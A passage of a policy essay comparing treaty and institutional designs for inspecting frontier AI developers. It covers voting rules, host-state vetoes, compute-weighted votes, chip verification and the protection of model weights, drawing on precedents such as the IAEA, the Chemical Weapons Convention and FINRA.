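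The Montreal Protocol is a better model for technical limits that need frequent changes. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on a gas that the treaty already covers. The change needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the others, and it then binds every member without another ratification. Members have always reached consensus on such changes, but they could have voted if talks had failed. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without them. If the first group were mainly the United States and China, either of them could probably block a change.

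The 1963 nuclear test ban is a less encouraging precedent for inspections. It began with the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, each of which can veto amendments. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The negotiators gave up on inspections and banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from abroad. Underground tests continued for decades. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

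The two authors concede that AI would be far harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and compare it to biological weapons instead. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, and they argue that it has reduced the danger even with weak enforcement. It may well have discouraged many governments from developing these weapons. But the Soviet Union, one of the three states chosen to keep the convention's official documents, ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, and the convention had no inspectors who could have exposed it. The Soviet case is more relevant to AI, where the main concern is what two powerful states might hide.

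They also suggest negotiating within the G7 or the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments. China belongs to neither. Starting there might have been practical in 2025, but it fits poorly with the 2026 argument that the two rivals should restrain each other.

Martin and Kelly answer those who think AGI is unlikely with the precautionary principle from environmental law, which says that a government should act against an enormous harm even if science cannot establish how probable it is. The principle offers reasonable support for measures that impose little burden, such as reporting. It is less helpful for choosing between more burdensome measures, because a government that fears a Chinese lead can also describe that lead as an enormous harm of uncertain probability.

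### Safety institutes with the power to pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would assign inspections to the existing network of national safety institutes. Their treaty would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's protection against theft and risk management. If the risks were unacceptable, the institutes could pause development.

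The institutes have no such power today. Governments would have to pass laws that turn these research bodies into regulators, and each institute would need a right to examine companies abroad or to rely on the work of the institutes in those countries.

The treaty would also need a rule for ordering a pause. The network had ten members, nine states and the EU, when it first met in November 2024. A government could use the power to stop a training run against a competitor if any one member could order a pause, while an institute could protect its own country's companies if all ten had to agree. A majority vote that excluded the host country's institute would avoid both problems. But the other nine would then decide whether to pause the training of an American model, and the White House would object at least as strongly as it has to the UN's panel. China was not among the ten, so a pause might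 also give Chinese developers time to catch up unless a separate agreement covered them.

A second choice is who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a model answers difficult questions about viruses, but testers cannot tell whether it would help an amateur make one. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views of such cases. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers of a real danger, such as a trial in which some amateurs use the model and others do not. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who favour strict limits on AI, would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The company could continue with the model under Righetti's standard but would have to stop under Miotti and Wasil's. Since evaluations often give unclear results, this choice could decide more cases than the institutes' votes would.

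Experts also disagree about how much computation should trigger oversight. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil suggest the lowest threshold, 10²¹ operations. Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times the lowest figure. A low threshold would require many more inspectors and would cover universities and small firms that pose little danger.

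Any threshold will also become outdated as training methods improve. Miotti and Wasil want governments to review their proposed threshold at a yearly meeting in Geneva, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend a review as often as every couple of months. A treaty that needs ratification for each amendment could not be updated that often, so officials or a small committee would have to change the threshold, as under the MIRI drafts.

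### An American body that developers pay for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States back a national standards body to review frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. Developers would fund the body, and most of its board members would be independent. The review could later become compulsory for companies that want to sell in the United States.

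Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) say in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the idea is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it and pay its fees. It writes rules, demands records, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

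As long as the AI review was voluntary, the body's authority would come from agreements with the companies, and a developer could probably ignore a bad result, though its reputation would suffer. A compulsory review would need a law, and the government would have to supervise the body closely. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits the power a private organisation may exercise without government control. A private body that could keep an AI model off the market would face the same constitutional challenge.

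No foreign government would have a vote. The board would make decisions, and if it used majority voting, its independent members could overrule the industry. Their independence would depend on who appointed them and where they had worked before. Funding might be a bigger problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one without much harm to its budget. Belfield counts only five to ten companies that international rules on frontier AI would need to cover. If one of them threatened to leave a voluntary body, the staff would have a strong reason to be lenient.

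Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal. Their support makes the body more likely to be created, but it also suggests that they expect its findings to cause them little trouble. FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its board found that its examiners had received repeated warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's fraud years before it collapsed.

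Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer Congress to create a new expert agency. Besides enforcing safety testing, it would promote competition and protect personal data, because rules for a few frontier companies would not address most of the industry's other problems. A private body could start sooner and might pay enough to attract engineers from AI companies. Either would improve on the administration's improvised controls of June 2026. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such improvised regulation less transparent and less stable than a law.

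America's allies have reason to doubt a body of this kind. In June the American government at first restricted Anthropic's Fable model only for non-Americans, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Three months later the White House asked developers to keep new models from Britain's testers. Other governments could learn nothing from even a technically excellent American review if Washington kept the results to itself.

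A compulsory review would also bind foreign developers. The French company Mistral would have to submit its models to an American body in which France had no vote. The US government could reply, as the EU does to American companies, that it regulates only what people sell in its own market. Supporters could add that only American law can compel most of the leading developers. Allied governments would still not have the test results. Regular access to the results, or seats for their experts on the review teams, would do more than these arguments to win their trust.

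Some allies have turned to a voluntary pledge, the Paris Call, in the meantime. Companies that sign it promise to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have signed. When Canada signed, the American and Chinese governments had not, and neither had Google, although the head of its AI laboratory wants a review before every release. BetaKit adds that nobody has explained how signatories would enforce the pledge.

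China has no role in Hassabis's body, and an American review could not easily reach Chinese models. Most of the best ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and a Chinese developer can publish its weights without selling anything in the United States. Mint considers a ban on such models hard to enforce, and many American firms rely on them. In the summer of 2026, Mint put the best Chinese models only months behind the American leaders. If American developers are several months ahead, a 30-day review would use up only part of their lead, which weakens the common complaint that inspection would let Chinese developers catch up.

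A review before release also does not cover what companies do with a model before they offer it to anyone. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during a test. To cover that period, the body would need inspectors in the laboratory during training and testing, like the embedded evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, and the power to stop work there.

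## Choosing a mandate and a voting rule for a body that inspects AI developers

A treaty for an AI inspectorate could combine one organisation's rule for sending a team with another's rule for judging findings. The table shows who makes each decision in nine of the arrangements described above and in three designs for AI.

| Body or draft | Creates the mandate | Sends the team | Can stop it | Adopts the finding | Imposes consequences |
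|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Treaty and an agreement with each state | Secretariat | A host that refuses entry, at the risk of a finding | Board, by a majority of those voting | Mainly the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (challenge inspection) | Treaty | Director-general, at any member's request | 31 of 41 council members | 28 of 41 council members | Conference; Security Council for sanctions |
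| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | Treaty | 30 of 51 council members | 26 of 51, after the team's first report | Council | Conference, which can turn to the UN |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Security Council | UNSCOM itself | A new resolution, subject to veto | Security Council | Security Council |
| ICAO | Assembly and an agreement with each state | Secretariat | A host that withholds agreement | ICAO, after the state replies | Other governments, by restricting airlines |
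| FATF | Member governments, without a treaty | FATF, in a regular cycle | A host that refuses, at the risk of being listed | Plenary; only consensus can change a rating | Plenary, banks and governments |
| WHO in Wuhan | World Health Assembly, on terms agreed with China | WHO and China | China | Chinese and international experts together | Nobody |
| British AI institute | British government and each developer | The institute | The developer, or Washington by pressing it | The institute | Nobody |
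| European Commission | EU law | The Commission | EU courts | The Commission | The Commission, subject to the courts |
| MIRI book draft (challenge inspection) | Treaty | Majority of a council of 15 | Eight members who withhold support | Council majority | Council and member states |
| MIRI paper (challenge inspection) | Treaty | The United States and China together | Either of them | Both together | Both together, or one state by "protective action" |
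| Trager and colleagues' organisation | Member states | The organisation, with the host's consent | The host, at the risk of losing its certificate | The organisation; voting rule open | Certified states, through trade bans |

Of the bodies that have sent inspection teams, only the Security Council and the European Commission can both judge a finding and impose heavy penalties for it. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on other governments to act on its findings, as ICAO does, so those governments would have to accept its council's voting rule.

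### An invented council of 15

Suppose a council has 15 members with one vote each, and one member requests an inspection of a developer in another member state. The host state and its four reliable allies oppose the request, three members abstain, and the remaining seven support it. Abstaining members are usually the easiest to persuade, so in the last column of the table, other members change their votes only if the abstaining members cannot reverse the result by themselves.

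| Rule | What it requires | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection | No inspection | All five opponents drop their objections |
| Simple majority of all members | 8 votes in favour | No inspection, by one vote | One abstaining member votes yes |
| Simple majority of those voting | 7 of 12 votes | Inspection goes ahead | Two abstaining members vote no |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 8 of 12 votes | No inspection, by one vote | All three abstaining members vote yes |
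| Three-quarters of all members to stop it | 12 votes to stop | Inspection goes ahead | All three abstaining members and four supporters vote to stop it |
| Host-state veto | The host's assent | No inspection | The host changes its mind |

The last column shows how much lobbying the host would have to do. If the rule counts all members, the host only needs the three undecided governments to keep abstaining. If it counts only those voting, the host has to persuade two of the undecided governments, or one that supports the inspection, to vote no. To win a vote to stop the inspection, the host would need all three undecided governments and four that want the inspection.

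Barring the host from voting would change none of the first five results. The host's allies would still block consensus, and seven votes would still be too few for a majority of all members or for two-thirds of the 11 votes cast. Barring the host would change the result under consensus only if it had no allies.

### Votes weighted by computing capacity

Weighted votes might persuade the United States to join a council in which it would otherwise expect to be outvoted. With a high threshold, a member with a large share of the votes can also have a veto. For example, a member with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block any decision that needs 85 per cent. The United States is the only IMF member with that power, as Forethought notes.

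An AI council could base its voting weights on computing capacity, much as Intelsat based them on members' use of its satellites. *Geopolitics of AI*, a web page by the American research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Weights based on that estimate would give all other countries together about 18 per cent of the votes.

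The treaty could also limit the largest share. Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent regardless of use. If an AI treaty did the same and divided the other 60 per cent in proportion to capacity, China would get about 21 per cent.

| Votes needed | Weights equal to computing shares | American share capped at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 per cent | The United States can pass a decision alone | Neither main host can pass or block a decision alone |
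| Two-thirds | The United States can pass a decision alone | The United States can block alone |
| 75 per cent | The United States can block alone | The United States can block alone |
| 85 per cent | The United States can block alone | The United States and China can each block alone |

Weights based on computing power would work especially badly in votes on inspections. The United States could stop an inspection of an American company by itself, even if stopping it took two-thirds of the votes. If the treaty barred the host from voting, the United States would hold 80 per cent of the remaining votes on a Chinese company and could order the inspection alone. In a vote on an American company, China would hold only 36 per cent, so it would have little reason to join on these terms.

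The shares also depend on what the treaty counts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's data on large clusters put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025, which is about the share needed to block a decision under an 85 per cent rule. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up roughly a third of China's total. China would have to declare these chips to claim votes for them, even though American export law barred them from reaching China.

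Any set of voting weights would soon be out of date. According to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips sold in the past year make up about 60 per cent of all capacity ever sold. The United States received about 78 per cent of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the Indian news site ABP Live. If that growth rate and that share held for another year, the American share of total capacity would rise from 72 to about 76 per cent, enough to meet a three-quarters threshold on its own.

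A fixed formula could update the voting weights automatically. The IMF instead requires 85 per cent of the vote to change them, so the United States can block any change that would reduce its share. An automatic formula would reward states for building the capacity that inspectors are supposed to watch, but states would also gain votes by declaring chips that they might otherwise hide.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists dominance by technologically advanced countries among the problems of AI governance, and recommends fair and transparent decision-making as a remedy. Weighting votes by computing power would build that dominance into the voting rule. But equal votes would give the United States and China together two votes out of nearly 200. At the World Bank's investment insurance agency, developed and developing countries have equal total votes. An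 AI treaty could adopt a similar compromise, with half the votes for states with frontier developers and half for all other states. That would suit votes on budgets and technical standards better than votes on a particular inspection, in which the largest host of AI developers would still have a direct interest.

### Inspecting companies or their regulators

If the body assessed only national regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose, most company secrets would stay in their home countries, but oversight of each developer would be only as good as its national regulator. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that industry could capture an AI governance institution. A government that regards its developers as national champions may also tolerate a weak regulator.

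In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) argues for direct inspection. The IAEA works inside nuclear plants, so countries without a nuclear programme get an assurance that none could obtain alone. Accascina asks why the testing available to Britain and the United States should not be available to the other 191 UN members. One answer is that developers give those two governments access voluntarily, and might resist a body that reported to all 193.

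*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) sketches an arrangement between the two for a hypothetical US-China agreement. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request managed access if they did not match. This plan uses the host's legal power over its companies without relying entirely on the host's word. The secretariat should also have the right to visit some sites at random, because records that match can still be false.

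Governments have not settled who would enforce such rules. The General Assembly was due to discuss responsibility for AI systems at an informal meeting on 15 December 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

### Routine inspections without a vote

A visit that needs no vote does not imply suspicion of the developer, and an inspectorate can plan it in advance. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin immediately by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt universities and small firms.

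Some checks need even fewer visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centres as moderately effective and intrusive only during setup by inspectors. It rates a newer method higher, which measures how quickly a chip responds to trusted servers in known places. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is near the server. Neither method can force anyone to comply.

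The main argument against relying on routine checks is that they mostly cover what states declare, as the IAEA learned in Iraq. States may also worry that the secretariat will gradually make the visits more intrusive. The treaty could list what inspectors may do on a routine visit and require a vote to add anything. The first list would have to be modest, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, including meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model.

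### A vote to start or a vote to stop

Requiring a majority vote to start an inspection protects companies from frivolous requests and gives the inspectors visible political support. If inspections instead go ahead unless a majority votes to stop them, governments that would rather abstain than offend the United States or China can't block one by abstaining. The rule can differ by type of access. Counting the chips in a suspected data centre reveals little beyond its size, so a vote to stop seems suitable. Opening a developer's code to inspectors could do lasting damage, so the accuser should have to win a majority first.

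An annual limit on requests would also reduce the risk of harassment, but engineers cannot calculate the right number. Daley points out that in the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to decide how much uncertainty they could accept, because seismology did not supply the figures they argued over. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same choice, and they know less about the consequences of a missed violation.

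### The host state's seat and vote

The two main hosts would probably insist on council seats, and a council without them would lack the members that know most about frontier AI. But a host that could vote on its own inspection would be judging its own case. The chemical weapons council lets the accuser and the accused keep their seats but excludes both from the decision on whether to inspect. Excluding the accuser matters for AI as well, because the accuser's own companies may compete with the one it wants inspected.

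Deciding which state counts as the host is harder than in chemical inspections. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A developer from one state may therefore train its model in another state, on chips owned by a company from a third. If the treaty barred only the state where the chips are from voting, the developer's own government could still vote to protect it. Barring all three states would reduce bias further, but with fewer states voting, it would be harder to reach a fixed number of votes to start an inspection.

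A seat on the body may not be enough to persuade a government to join if it expects to win the AI race. Daley argues that monitoring suits rivals who both fear being surprised. If a large lead brought a lasting advantage, the leader would lose by giving others warning, and only the trailing state would want inspectors.

### Technical findings and political judgements

Inspectors can establish some facts, such as how many operations a training run used or how a model scored on a test, without making a political judgement. Baker and colleagues caution that a separate analysis is needed to show whether a limit on operations or test scores reduces the danger. The secretariat could therefore publish its measurements without a vote, and the council could decide whether they amount to a breach.

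This division would protect inspectors from pressure to change their findings, but the council could still ignore what they report. Daley's hypothetical agreement addresses this by defining a significant breach and its consequences in advance. A government then knows what it risks, and its allies would find it harder to excuse a breach. However, these definitions would quickly become outdated as AI changes, and a developer could look for a dangerous method that they do not cover.

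At the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, which is another way to prevent inaction. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* recommends the WTO's dispute system as an example of clear rules. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A losing state could then avoid a final ruling by appealing. An AI treaty with a similar rule would also have to prevent a single member from blocking the appointment of inspectors or judges.

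Some monitoring devices could also shut chips down, so the same device would both find a violation and impose the penalty. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. That would guard against misuse by one government, but it would also let any of the others block it.

### An end date or a permanent mandate

A permanent mandate would keep one dissatisfied power from ending the inspections by refusing to renew them, as Russia did with the Syria team. But an end date could make joining easier for governments that cannot predict how AI will develop. Intelsat began with temporary agreements that guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 per cent of the votes, according to Forethought. Nine years later, its members replaced them with the agreements that capped the US share at 40 per cent.

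An AI treaty could similarly require members to renegotiate after five years, but keep inspections going until they adopt a new text. That would give the states that benefit most from the old text less reason to compromise. Penalties, however, could end after a fixed time unless the council votes to extend them. A state would then have more to gain from cooperating than Iraq had under its open-ended embargo.

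### Model weights and trade secrets

Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, warns that access that reassures one state can expose another's secrets. A log detailed enough to prove that a training run stayed within a limit may also reveal how the developer trains its models. Better software would find more violations in the log but also help a rival infer more about the developer's methods.

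A developer would therefore like inspectors to see very little. Inspectors have good reason to want to see more, because a company could show them a safer model than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart describe a possible solution in which part of a chip runs only code that both sides have approved, and neither side sees the other's sensitive data. Inspectors could run their tests there and confirm that the model matches the one in use. But existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

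Other checks do not involve the model. Scher and Thiergart consider one of these promising. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could verify the connections without reading any code.

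Inspectors could also interview staff or rely on whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple, with precedents elsewhere, but are unsure how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on whether those people can lie without being caught. Employees could also accidentally reveal trade secrets in interviews, so the treaty would need to limit what inspectors can ask.

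Even with these methods, inspectors will sometimes need access to the weights. The treaty could require inspectors to run their tests on the developer's computers and leave without a copy. Testing would be slower and the developer might try to watch it, but the weights would be less likely to leak. As Biometric Update notes, nobody can recall a model's weights once they have left the developer's control.

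### Keeping up with training and releases

Forethought observes that the IAEA was founded in 1957 but took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only in 1968. AI would change far more in 11 years. If a treaty fixed a computing threshold and took three years to ratify, chip makers would by then be selling about 16 times as much computing power each quarter, assuming that You's growth rate continued. A small technical committee could update the threshold faster, but this would give unelected officials more power over companies.

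The vote on an inspection is a smaller source of delay. If a training run lasts three months, even the 96 hours that the test-ban treaty allows for a decision would take less than 5 per cent of that time. Releases are harder to inspect before they happen, since a company can publish a finished model in an afternoon. The AI treaty could let the director-general order a developer to preserve its logs and model files as soon as a request arrives, which would protect the evidence with little burden on the company. Delaying a release would be a much greater burden, so governments might reserve that decision for the council, with a deadline of a few days.

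*The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 proposal by a researcher named Robinson for the United States and China to negotiate a first version of an international AI agency by 2028. Two years would be very short for a full treaty, but the two governments might agree by then to count each other's chips, since inspectors can already do that without seeing a model.
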